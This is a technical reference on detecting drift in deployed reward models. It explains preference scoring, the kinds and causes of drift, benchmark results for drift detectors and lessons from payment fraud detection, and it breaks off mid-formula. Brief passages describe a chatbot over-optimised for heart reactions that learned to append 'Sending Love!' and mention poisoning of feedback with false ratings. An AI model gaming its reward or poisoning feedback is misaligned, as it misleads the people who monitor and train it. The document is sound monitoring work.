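# Detecting and classifying drift in deployed reward models

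## Reward models and the kinds of drift that can affect them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers people would like better. Developers of language models use it as a cheaper substitute for asking people. It learns from judgements people made during some past period, then scores prompts and answers that no person has looked at. Drift is a change over time in the data or in the judgements people make. For example, users may start asking about other things, people may come to want something else from an answer, an engineer may replace a component, or someone may submit false ratings. Any of these can cause the scores to stop matching human judgement.

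Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the approach for tasks that come without a score, such as answering emails, where the user often has only an implicit idea of what a good job would be. They proposed to learn a reward function from the user's feedback and to train an agent on it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Both processes ran at once, so the user kept giving feedback while the agent learned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, observe that developers instead train most reward models once and then use them as fixed scorers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) objects to this practice because human preferences are "neither homogeneous nor static". A fixed scorer cannot follow a change in what people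 want, so someone has to notice the change from outside the model.

### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a rater preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a set of 40,476 pairs that NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, averaged them, and rounded the result. It discarded pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and left ties out of the training. The labels used to train a reward model have therefore already been processed, and a change in the processing would change the labels too.

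The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe for turning such pairs into a scorer. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the raters' choices. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths added together. Writing the strength as e^r gives

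P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.8. The gap is 1.2 and its sigmoid is 0.77, so the model predicts that a rater will choose answer a 77% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.26 if the rater chose answer a and 1.46 if the rater chose answer b. Lowering the average penalty over thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

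The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the 77% unchanged. And because the two answers in a pair share a prompt, training on pairs does not directly determine how the scores for one prompt should compare with the scores for another. This matters for monitoring because the average score is the obvious first thing to plot. Two reward models could average 3 and −40 on the same answers and still rank the answers to every prompt identically. Even with one frozen model, the average can climb just because the mix of prompts has changed. Liu and colleagues advise reading such scores mainly as rankings unless someone has explicitly checked their calibration.

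Finished reward models are best known for their use in further training the policy, the language model whose answers they score. This training adjusts the policy's parameters to favor higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists other uses, including reranking, filtering and automated evaluation. In reranking, the policy writes several answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested this "best-of-N" selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and the results of the answers they selected. Filtering discards low-scoring examples before they enter a training set.

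Reward models can also serve as monitors. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta to predict the chance that a user of the company's chatbot would put a heart on a message. The researchers used it to score the answers of ten successive chatbot versions to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version earned in live tests, and the paper recommends the score as one check that a new version must pass before release. If the reward model drifts, this check will pass the wrong versions without any visible fault.

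### Three kinds of drift, at four speeds

Each item in the data has an input and a label. For a preference pair, the input is the prompt with its two answers, and the label is the rater's choice. For a thumbs-up, the input is the prompt with one answer. The probability of meeting a particular item splits into two factors:

P(input, label) = P(input) · P(label given input).

P(input) describes what users ask and what the policy answers. P(label given input) describes how people judge it.

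**Covariate drift** is a change in P(input) alone. For example, a chatbot that mostly received questions about recipes might become popular with people filing their taxes. Raters would judge any given answer as they did before, but the reward model would now be scoring answers on a topic that was rare in its training data. Its accuracy may or may not fall, depending on how well it generalises.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(label given input), which means that people shown the same prompt and the same two answers come to prefer the other answer. Suppose raters compare an effusive cover letter with a dry one. Most prefer the effusive letter at first, but two years later, after reading many effusive letters, most prefer the dry one.

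**Label drift** is a change in how often each label occurs, while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. For example, an app might make its thumbs-up button bigger, and people might then press it twice as often, on the same sorts of answers as before.

Label drift overlaps with the other two kinds, because by Bayes' rule it generally changes both factors. After the redesign, the same answer has about twice the chance of a thumbs-up, though nobody's opinion of it has changed. The ranking of answers stays the same, because the odds of a thumbs-up rise by the same factor for every answer. The raw numbers can change much more, as with Meta's heart predictor. About 0.1% of live messages received a heart, and Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data so that the model had enough positive examples. If the model is well calibrated to its training data, an output of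 50% corresponds to a live chance of roughly 0.9%. The ranking is still correct, but reading that output as a forecast would overstate the chance of a heart by a factor of more than fifty.

Authors use drift terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. It calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift and a change in the labels given to the same inputs "actual" drift. A product that advertises concept drift detection may therefore monitor only the inputs.

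Lu and colleagues also distinguish four patterns of drift over time. Abrupt drift replaces the old situation with a new one almost at once, as when raters receive new guidelines. In gradual drift, the old and new situations alternate until the new one takes over, as would happen if a company moved its rating work from one contractor to another, a few more batches each week. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when patience with long answers declines slightly every month. Recurring drift brings back an earlier situation, as when homework questions return every exam season. Abrupt drift is easier to detect because a drift detector can compare data from before and after the change, while incremental drift may never make two neighbouring weeks look different.

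### Why the balance of labels says little about pairs

The cheapest statistic to watch on labelled data is the share of each label. On preference pairs it is almost useless, because well-run labelling projects put the two answers in random order. Suppose raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability q, and a fair coin decides which answer they see first. The probability that the first answer wins is

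½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½,

whatever q may be. If the whole population swung from preferring a nine times in ten to preferring b nine times in ten, the share of wins for the first answer would not move.

Published data sets nearly reach this balance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may favour whatever they read last. In the later HelpSteer3 data, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. A sudden shift in this balance would justify an alarm, but it would indicate a fault in the shuffling or a new habit among raters and would not show which answers people like.

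Swapping the answers does not cancel the strength of the preference. In HelpSteer3, raters from one contractor tended to give firm judgements and raters from another gave hedged ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their staff differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. If a stream switched from one contractor to the other, label strength could change clearly while the balance of wins stayed at one half.

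Absolute ratings involve no coin toss that could hide a change. If hearts rose from 0.1% of messages to 0.2%, something would have changed, but the frequency alone would not be enough to identify the cause. The answers might have improved. Han and colleagues also found that hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so more conversations of that kind would raise the rate even if quality stayed the same.

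### What unlabelled data and old test sets cannot show

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while prompts, answers and scores accumulate for free. However, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels, a detector can find only changes that involve P(input). In the cover-letter example, the prompts, the drafts and the reward model's scores could be identical in both years. The change is entirely in the raters' choices, which nobody has collected.

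Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the way inputs change does not, in general, indicate what happened to the labels. Labelled data from the past and unlabelled data from the present determine a classifier's accuracy only if a further assumption specifies the new P(label given input).

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are long and half are short, and users approve of 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. A crude scorer that predicts approval for every long answer and disapproval for every short one is right 70% of the time. Later, two thirds of the answers are long. If users still approve of long and short answers at the same rates, the scorer's accuracy has fallen to 67%. But the same change in length would occur if approval had risen from 40% of ratings to 80%, while approved and disapproved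 answers each kept their old mix of long and short. In that case, accuracy would have risen to 73%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show whether the scorer got better or worse.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, meet the same obstacle when choosing cut-offs for a classifier that may return several labels. They could not determine the right cut-offs even from unlimited unlabelled inputs, but could with a labelled sample from the new period. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

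Unlabelled monitoring can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose a method that estimates accuracy from a classifier's confidence, and across their image and text benchmarks it was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. It works for some kinds of change, but the unlabelled data cannot confirm that a given change is one of them. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) also points out that existing unlabelled detectors raise an alarm at any change in the data, including changes that do not harm the classifier. An operator who relies on them should expect false alarms when new topics appear and no alarm when tastes change.

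A fixed test set has labels, but re-running it on a reward model with fixed weights cannot detect changes in what people want. RewardBench, a popular benchmark, contains 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. These labels do not change, and the model computes the same score for the same text every time. The model's accuracy on RewardBench therefore stays the same even if people's preferences change, apart from the occasional near-tie that rounding on different hardware might flip.

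If a reward model's results on a fixed set of labeled pairs change, the weights or the software around them must have changed, because nothing else could affect those results. Only fresh labels can show whether the model's agreement with people has declined. Raters can judge the same pairs again, which tests whether people have changed, or judge newly collected pairs, which also tests the reward model on current inputs.

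Fresh labels are noisy, however. With 400 new pairs and a true agreement rate of 75%, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way, so a three-point fall would be hard to detect. People also contradict themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 participants over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. The rate may well differ for rating chatbot answers, but some inconsistency must exist there too, so a monitor that treats every reversed label as a change of values will report changes that haven't happened.

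### Four causes behind the same symptom

The kinds of drift describe how the probabilities changed. An operator also needs to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. The cases in this reference fall into four groups by cause.

The inputs may have changed because users bring new topics or languages, or because the policy has started to write differently. Training a policy on the reward model's scores can cause this second kind of change. When Meta's researchers optimized a chatbot too strongly for heart reactions, it began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which raised its score. Liu and colleagues list periodic re-annotation and retraining among the running costs of a reward model because, as the policy improves, its answers move away from the ones the reward model learned from.

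Raters may have come to demand more from an answer before accepting it (a standard change) or to want different things from it (a value change). The mix of raters may also have changed, even if no individual has. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the preference probability for a pair as an average over the population of raters, so it depends on who is in that population. Suppose professional raters choose the concise answer 80% of the time and ordinary users choose it 40% of the time. A pool with three professionals to every user chooses the concise answer 70% of the time, while a pool with one professional to nine users chooses it 44% of the time, so changing the mix reverses the majority preference. Whether to retrain on the new labels then depends on whose preferences the developer meant to capture, and a drift test cannot determine this.

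Scores may drift because a model or its software has changed. This could be a new version of the reward model, or of the language model prompted to grade answers (an LLM judge). Liu and colleagues also count rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalisation rules as parts of the reward function, and recommend recording a version of each. Editing any of them can change the scores suddenly, even when the weights, users and raters stay the same.

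Finally, someone may have poisoned the feedback by inserting false ratings to change what a model learns. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", and they kept adversarial examples in the training data for their heart predictor, relying on a separate safety model to counter the effect. Poisoning is hard to distinguish from concept drift under the scheme above, because in both cases the inputs are familiar but their labels have changed. New false ratings can't affect a frozen reward model until someone retrains it, but an alarm about changed labels is the usual reason for retraining.

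## Fourteen drift detectors tested on changes of known date

An operator who collects fresh labels can use them to monitor the reward model's error rate. Each time a rater judges a new preference pair, the operator records a 1 if the reward model scored the rejected answer higher and a 0 if it agreed with the rater. The average of this stream is the error rate. It varies by chance, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is too large to be chance.

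Researchers have proposed many such rules, mostly for classifiers of data such as sensor readings. The rules are hard to compare on real data because nobody knows exactly when the data changed. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, avoided this problem by inserting changes at known points into seven real data sets, then compared 14 drift detectors on them. None of the data involved reward models, but 12 of the detectors need only a stream of errors, so they would run unmodified on the operator's ones and zeros.

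### Rules for watching an error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues described one of the simplest rules, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i labels, DDM computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. DDM gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and raises an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

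Suppose a reward model disagrees with raters on 30% of the first 1,000 pairs and 40% of later pairs. If, for simplicity, the errors arrive at exactly those rates, p + s is lowest at label 1,000, where s_min = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 0.0145. The warning line is 0.300 + 2 × 0.0145 = 0.3290, and the alarm line is 0.300 + 3 × 0.0145 = 0.3435. After n further labels, the model has made 300 + 0.4n errors on 1,000 + n pairs.

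| Labels since the jump | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 / 1,000 = 0.3000 | 0.0145 | 0.3145 | none |
| 185 | 374 / 1,185 = 0.3156 | 0.0135 | 0.3291 | warning |
| 452 | 480.8 / 1,452 = 0.3311 | 0.0124 | 0.3435 | alarm |

At 50 labels a day, the alarm takes nine days to go off. Real raters would make errors at uneven intervals, so the alarm could go off much earlier or later.

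Much of the delay is due to the first 1,000 labels, which stay in the average until DDM raises an alarm and resets. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, describes this as DDM's main drawback. The longer a reward model has performed steadily, the slower DDM becomes. After 10,000 labels at 30%, the same jump would need about 1,030 further labels to set off the alarm.

Page-Hinkley, a much older test, keeps a running total instead. For each observation (1 or 0), it adds the observation minus the average so far and minus a small allowance δ. The total tends to fall while nothing changes and rise when errors become more frequent. The test raises an alarm when the total is more than λ above its lowest past value. A large λ gives fewer false alarms but may cause the test to miss more changes (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017, *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners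 and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*).

In the invented stream, with δ = 0.005, the first label after the jump adds about 0.095 to the total on average. Later labels add less because the running average moves toward the new error rate. The total passes 50 after about 710 labels and 100 after about 2,000. It never gets much above 200, so with λ = 300 the alarm would never go off.

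ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing) keeps a window of observations that grows while the stream is stable. It cuts the window in two at many different points and compares the average error before and after each cut. If the averages for any cut differ by more than a limit ε, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops old observations. For a window of n observations cut into parts of n₀ and n₁, the limit is

ε = √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ).

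Here δ is the false-alarm probability the operator will accept. The limit is strict because ADWIN tests many cuts. With δ = 0.002, the jump from 30% to 40% would exceed the limit only after about 4,200 further labels. Practical versions of ADWIN use a tighter formula that includes the measured variance, and would detect the jump after about 1,100. ADWIN's advantage is that nobody has to choose the length of the recent period in advance.

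STEPD, by contrast, uses a recent window of fixed size. Nishida and Yamauchi (2007), in *Detecting Concept Drift Using Statistical Testing*, introduced it as a way to detect drift from a small number of examples. It applies a standard test for equal proportions, comparing the error rate in the recent window with the rate before it:

z = (recent rate − earlier rate) / √( p(1 − p) · (1/n_recent + 1/n_earlier) ),

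where p is the error rate over both periods together. Lu and colleagues give the suggested significance levels as 0.05 for a warning and 0.003 for an alarm, which correspond to a z of roughly 2 and 3.

On the invented stream, a window of 300 labels gives a z of about 3.2 once it contains only new labels, so the alarm comes within 300 labels of the change, well before DDM's. A window of 100 gives a z of only about 2, which is borderline for a warning, and would raise an alarm only if it happened to contain more errors than expected. A short window fills quickly but reliably detects only large changes.

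SEED resembles ADWIN but groups the errors into blocks and tests only the cuts between them. The benchmark's settings use blocks of 32 to 256 observations. SEED further reduces the number of cuts by merging neighbouring blocks whose averages are nearly equal, since a change is unlikely to lie between them.

Most of the other error-based detectors are related to these. Page-Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM, and RDDM is a revision of DDM. EWMA and GMA use moving averages that give recent errors more weight. The two HDDM variants compare averages against a limit derived from Hoeffding's inequality, as ADWIN's is.

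### Two detectors that need no labels

The other two detectors in the benchmark, ABCD(X) and STUDD, run on unlabelled data. *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Heyden, Fouché and colleagues, 2023) describes ABCD, which is designed for data in which each item consists of many numbers. ABCD uses an initial sample, 100 items by default, to learn to compress each item into fewer numbers and reconstruct the original from them. It then measures how far each new item's reconstruction is from the original. If the inputs change, the compression learned on the old ones should fit less well, so the average reconstruction error should rise.

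ABCD looks for a change in that error by trying different cuts, as ADWIN does. For each cut, it calculates an upper bound on the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large, and it raises an alarm if the smallest bound falls below a threshold. It can also report which input numbers the change affected. The benchmark applied this method to the inputs under the name ABCD(X) and the same test to prediction errors as ABCD.

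For a reward model, ABCD could take embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. It could compress the embeddings of prompts and answers and detect texts whose embeddings it reconstructs badly.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, trained a second model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the model in use, the teacher. Both models then process every new input, and an ordinary drift detector monitors how often they differ. The student learned to copy the teacher on the old inputs, so it should copy less well when the inputs change. An operator could train a small student to predict which of two answers the reward model will score higher, and then monitor the rate of mismatches.

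The same study shows how this can fail. One of its 19 data streams recorded demand for rental bikes, which a classifier had to label as high or low. The classifier's labels matched the true ones hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). STUDD raised no alarm, which can happen when the student keeps agreeing with its teacher while both are wrong. A detector that received every true label immediately triggered retraining, which raised kappa to 0.31.

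Across the 19 streams, Cerqueira and colleagues ranked ten ways of deciding when to retrain, by the accuracy of the resulting classifier. STUDD had an average rank of 6.97, against 7.82 for never retraining (lower is better). An error-based detector did about equally well with all the labels (4.34) and a random half of them (4.32), so even a partial supply of labels worked better than STUDD's substitute for them. Retraining at fixed intervals without a detector ranked best, at 4.16, but used nearly every label. People have to produce each label for a reward model, so saving labels is much of the reason for having a detector.

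### Inserting a change into real data

The seven data sets in the 2026 benchmark cover subjects such as electricity prices, forest types, rainfall and gas sensors. Each contributed between 8,563 and 100,000 examples. The researchers shuffled the examples to break up any changes already present. They then picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream and altered the examples after it in one of four ways.

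- **Feature filtering** removes every example in which one chosen input number is above its earlier median. This is covariate drift.
- **Feature permutation** puts the input numbers in a new order and keeps the labels. A classifier that learned to read temperature in the first column now finds something else there.
- **Class prior drift** randomly drops examples with one chosen label, which makes that label rarer. This is label drift.
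- **Class swap** replaces one chosen label with another and leaves the inputs alone. This is concept drift, and the closest of the four to a change in what raters prefer.

The change was either abrupt or gradual. When it was gradual, the share of altered examples rose steadily over 500 to 2,500 examples. The team ran 50 trials for each combination of data set and type of change, with a new shuffle and starting point each time.

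Class swap is a less natural test than it seems, because the electricity and rainfall data have only two labels. Replacing one with the other gives every later example the same label, and a classifier that continues to learn will soon always predict it. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be raters who suddenly always choose the first answer shown, which would suggest a broken rating form more than a change in preferences.

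Detectors also have settings, such as Page-Hinkley's λ or STEPD's window size. Tuning these on the test data makes the results look better than they should. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore chose the settings for each data set by trying 30 random combinations on the other six. An operator who has never recorded a real drift in a reward model likewise has to use settings chosen on other data.

### What counts as a correct alarm

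An alarm counted as correct if it came after the change began and no more than a set number of examples after the change was complete. The limit was between 500 and 2,500 examples, depending on the data set. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes detected. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Heyden and colleagues had used an F1 score with no such time limit, so a very late alarm could count as much as a prompt one in their tests.

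A detector's precision depends partly on how many labels come before the change. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 labels on average and exactly one correct alarm for each change. If the change comes after 5,000 labels, the detector raises an average of half a false alarm before the correct one, and precision is about 67%. If it comes after 60,000 labels, there are six false alarms on average, and precision is about 14%. The number of labels before the change varied by about this much across the benchmark's streams.

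An operator would probably learn more from measures that count labels directly. The MOA chapter lists the mean time between false alarms, the mean time to detection and the share of changes missed. An operator who knows how many labels arrive per day can convert the two times into days. The 2026 benchmark reports false alarms per unit of time, and detection delay as a fraction of the permitted maximum. The delay figure leaves out missed changes, so a detector that catches only the easiest changes can appear fast.

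### SEED and STEPD lead, with many false alarms

The researchers ranked the 14 detectors by F1 score on each of the seven data sets, then averaged each detector's ranks. An average rank of 1.0 means first place on every data set. The table gives the average ranks for nine of the detectors on abrupt changes, with average F1 scores in brackets.

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap |
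|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 (0.24) | 2.7 (0.61) | 3.9 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.37) |
| STEPD | 3.4 (0.26) | 3.7 (0.53) | 4.3 (0.28) | 2.4 (0.33) |
| ADWIN | 4.1 (0.24) | 7.6 (0.27) | 4.1 (0.31) | 7.1 (0.16) |
| ABCD | 8.1 (0.11) | 3.9 (0.51) | 8.0 (0.16) | 3.6 (0.25) |
| DDM | 7.3 (0.16) | 11.4 (0.02) | 6.0 (0.19) | 9.9 (0.09) |
| EWMA | 9.7 (0.09) | 12.9 (0.00) | 9.4 (0.06) | 10.9 (0.03) |
| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 (0.02) | 12.9 (0.00) | 11.6 (0.06) | 10.1 (0.09) |
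| STUDD | 6.4 (0.17) | 6.8 (0.27) | 9.9 (0.10) | 9.6 (0.11) |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.98) | 13.1 (0.00) | 13.1 (0.00) |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. They ranked first and second on class swaps, with average ranks of 1.1 and 2.4 for abrupt changes and 1.9 and 2.0 for gradual ones. But even they did poorly in absolute terms. SEED's F1 score was 0.37 on abrupt class swaps. On gradual ones, its recall was 0.59 and its precision was 0.23, so about three of every four alarms were false.

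A detector that raises alarms all the time can also rank well. GMA had the best average rank on gradual feature filtering, 3.9, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.07. It caught every change because it raised alarms almost constantly. DDM ranked first on gradual class-prior changes with a precision of 0.08. Gama and colleagues had reported that DDM never raised an alarm on a set of census records, which they took as evidence of robustness to false alarms, but over 90% of its alarms on these class-prior changes were false.

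ABCD(X) had the most uneven results. When the researchers permuted the features abruptly, it came first on all seven data sets, with an F1 score of 0.98. When they swapped labels, it scored zero, which was inevitable because its inputs had not changed. But it also scored only 0.02 on feature filtering, which changes only the inputs. Cerqueira and colleagues say the two label-free detectors do better on feature changes than on label changes, but for ABCD(X) that holds only for permutation.

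A likely reason is that filtering removes examples without adding unfamiliar ones. The remaining examples fall within the range of data on which ABCD(X) learned its compression, so it can still reconstruct them. The best version of ABCD averaged an F1 score of 0.90 in Heyden and colleagues' own tests, but most changes in those tests were far more drastic. The researchers sorted data by label so that, for instance, sensor readings from one human activity were followed by readings from another. If a chatbot's users stopped asking about cooking but still asked about everything else, ABCD(X) might well raise no alarm, though it would have a better chance of detecting a change if they began writing in a new language.

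Page-Hinkley and EWMA ranked near the bottom almost throughout. Cerqueira and colleagues found that both still performed poorly after tuning and suggest that they have fundamental limitations. This may be too harsh on Page-Hinkley. The available settings included six forgetting factors between 0.5 and 0.999. If the factor works in the usual way, by shrinking the running total before each addition, a value of 0.9 keeps the total below 10 even when every prediction is wrong, so the detector could never reach the lowest available threshold of 30 and raise an alarm. Three of the six factors have this problem, although a random search would also have tried workable ones.

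A stronger reason for doubt comes from a side experiment that repeated the class-swap test on the electricity data with five classifiers. Page-Hinkley's F1 score was 0.06 or less with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth, an ensemble called OzaBoost. That matched STEPD's score and was close to SEED's 0.82. The detectors' ranking was broadly similar across classifiers, but a detector that fails on one model can evidently work on another.

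### Applying the results to a reward model

These results make SEED a sensible first choice for a stream of disagreements between a reward model and its raters. STEPD scored nearly as well but depended heavily on tuning, while SEED did about as well with its default settings. That difference matters when there are no past drifts to tune on. However, the recommendation is an inference from other kinds of data, and several conditions of the test do not hold for reward models.

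The main classifier probably made drift harder to detect than it would be in a frozen reward model. It was a Hoeffding tree, a simple decision tree that learns from each example as it arrives. After a change it began to learn the new pattern, so its errors could fall again before a detector had gathered enough evidence. A frozen reward model's error rate stays high for as long as the change lasts, which gives a detector more time.

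In the benchmark, however, the true label arrived immediately after every prediction. A reward model may score millions of answers for every few hundred that a rater checks, and the labels may arrive late. The benchmark's maximum delay of 2,500 labels would amount to 50 days for an operator who collects 50 labels a day. Because detectors measure time in labels, a slow change in preferences can look as abrupt in the data as a sudden one if few labels arrive while it happens.

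Label noise adds to the delay. If raters mislabel 10% of pairs, a true rise of ten percentage points in disagreement appears as a rise of only eight, because the errors hide some real disagreements and create some false ones. In the DDM example, a jump from 30% to 38% would trigger the alarm after about 665 labels instead of 452.

Shuffling also removed any pattern in time, and reward-model labels are likely to have such patterns. One rater may label 20 pairs in a sitting, and a strict rater's batch will contain many disagreements in a row. DDM's formula for the standard deviation assumes that errors are independent. If labels within a batch of 20 have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the error rate is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what the formula gives. The true standard deviation is then 40% larger, so DDM's alarm line, nominally three standard deviations above the minimum, is only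 a little more than two above it. False alarms would become more common, adding to those caused by repeating the test after every label. Interleaving labels from many raters would reduce the problem.

DDM's original remedy does not transfer well to reward models either. Gama and colleagues discard the old classifier after an alarm and train a new one on the examples collected since the warning. In the invented stream, those examples would number fewer than 300 pairs, while the HelpSteer3 preference set has more than 40,000. The operator would have to respond to the alarm by collecting more labels, and could start at the warning.

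The benchmark's method may be more useful to a reward-model team than its rankings. A team with several thousand past labels could replay them in their original order, keeping the real batches and the gaps between them. It could then reverse the raters' choices after a chosen date for one kind of pair, such as a long answer against a short one. Running SEED, STEPD and DDM over many of these replays would show how many days each detector takes to raise an alarm on the team's own data. Replays without the reversal would give the false alarm rate, if preferences were stable over the period.

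## Payment fraud, where labels arrive late

The drift benchmark supplied the true label immediately after every prediction, which rarely happens in practice. Companies that screen card payments for fraud work under conditions much closer to those of a reward model's operator. Their staff can check only a few payments a day, selected by the classifier, and most other labels arrive days or weeks later. Researchers have studied this problem on tens of millions of real payments, and some have looked for ways to detect a change before the labels arrive.

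### How a payment gets its label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds. A classifier then estimates the probability that each authorised payment is fraudulent, and the riskiest payments go to investigators, who phone the cardholders and record what they learn. Every other payment stays unlabelled until a cardholder disputes it. If nobody disputes it within a set period, the company records it as genuine.

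The early labels cover only a small share of payments. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) used 2013 data averaging about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day. They assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day, so even if every alert had been correct, the checks would have found only about a third of the frauds.

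*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2022) measured the delay in a working system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of their first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days, though cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for labels that depend on disputes or investigations. For consumer loans, the delay is 12 to 36 months.

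A reward model also gets a few labels quickly and other evidence late, for example when a programmer finds a bug in code that scored well. But late evidence is far more complete for payments. A fraud victim can see the loss on a bank statement, so a month without a complaint is good evidence that a payment was genuine. A user who believed a false answer may never find out, so treating silence as approval is much riskier for answers than for payments.

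Some evidence about a payment arrives after the prediction but before the label. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of compromised cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud. Their model, which used the payments before and after the one being classified, caught more frauds than a similar model that used only the earlier ones. The equivalent for a chatbot would be the user's next few messages. A user who repeats the question or pastes in an error message gives a hint about the previous answer within minutes, though a much less reliable one than a rater's judgement.

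### Learning from early and late labels separately

The obvious way to use both sets of labels is to put them together and train one classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the investigators' recent labels and another on the older, nearly complete ones. They averaged the two outputs:

P(fraud) = ½ · P_early(fraud) + ½ · P_late(fraud).

In the 2015 experiments, the late labels arrived after seven days. The early classifier therefore learned from only 700 checked payments, while the late one learned from 16 days of full data. The table gives the average share of the 100 daily alerts that were real frauds.

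| Classifier | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 0.540 | 0.549 |
| All labels in one training set | 0.563 | 0.559 |
| Early labels only | 0.609 | 0.596 |
| Average of early and late classifiers | 0.697 | 0.657 |

On the 2013 data, the average of the two classifiers found about 13 more frauds per 100 alerts than the classifier trained on everything together. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think the many old payments had outweighed the 700 new labels. The averaged classifier also coped better with change. In the 2017 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined non-consecutive months to create ten streams with an abrupt change in the middle. After the join, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the averaged classifier and by 12.5% with the classifier trained only on late labels.

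However, a classifier trained only on the early labels was good at picking the riskiest payments but by far the worst at ranking all payments, because it had learned almost nothing about ordinary ones. Similarly, a reward model retrained only on the answers that reviewers happened to check could improve on the disputed cases but get worse on everything else, which is most of what it scores.

### What checking only the alerts can hide

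Selective checking distorts monitoring as well as training. Suppose a reward model compares 10,000 pairs of answers a day. It gives nearly equal scores to the two answers in 1,000 of those pairs, and reviewers check 100 of these close pairs. They disagree with the model on 40% of close pairs and would disagree on 10% of the others, so the overall error rate is 13%. Then tastes change, and disagreement on the other 9,000 pairs doubles to 20%. The overall error rate rises to 22%, but reviewers still disagree with the model on 40% of the pairs they check, so a detector that relies on their labels would miss the change.

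Statisticians often correct for selective samples by weighting each labelled case by

w = P(checked) / P(checked | input, label),

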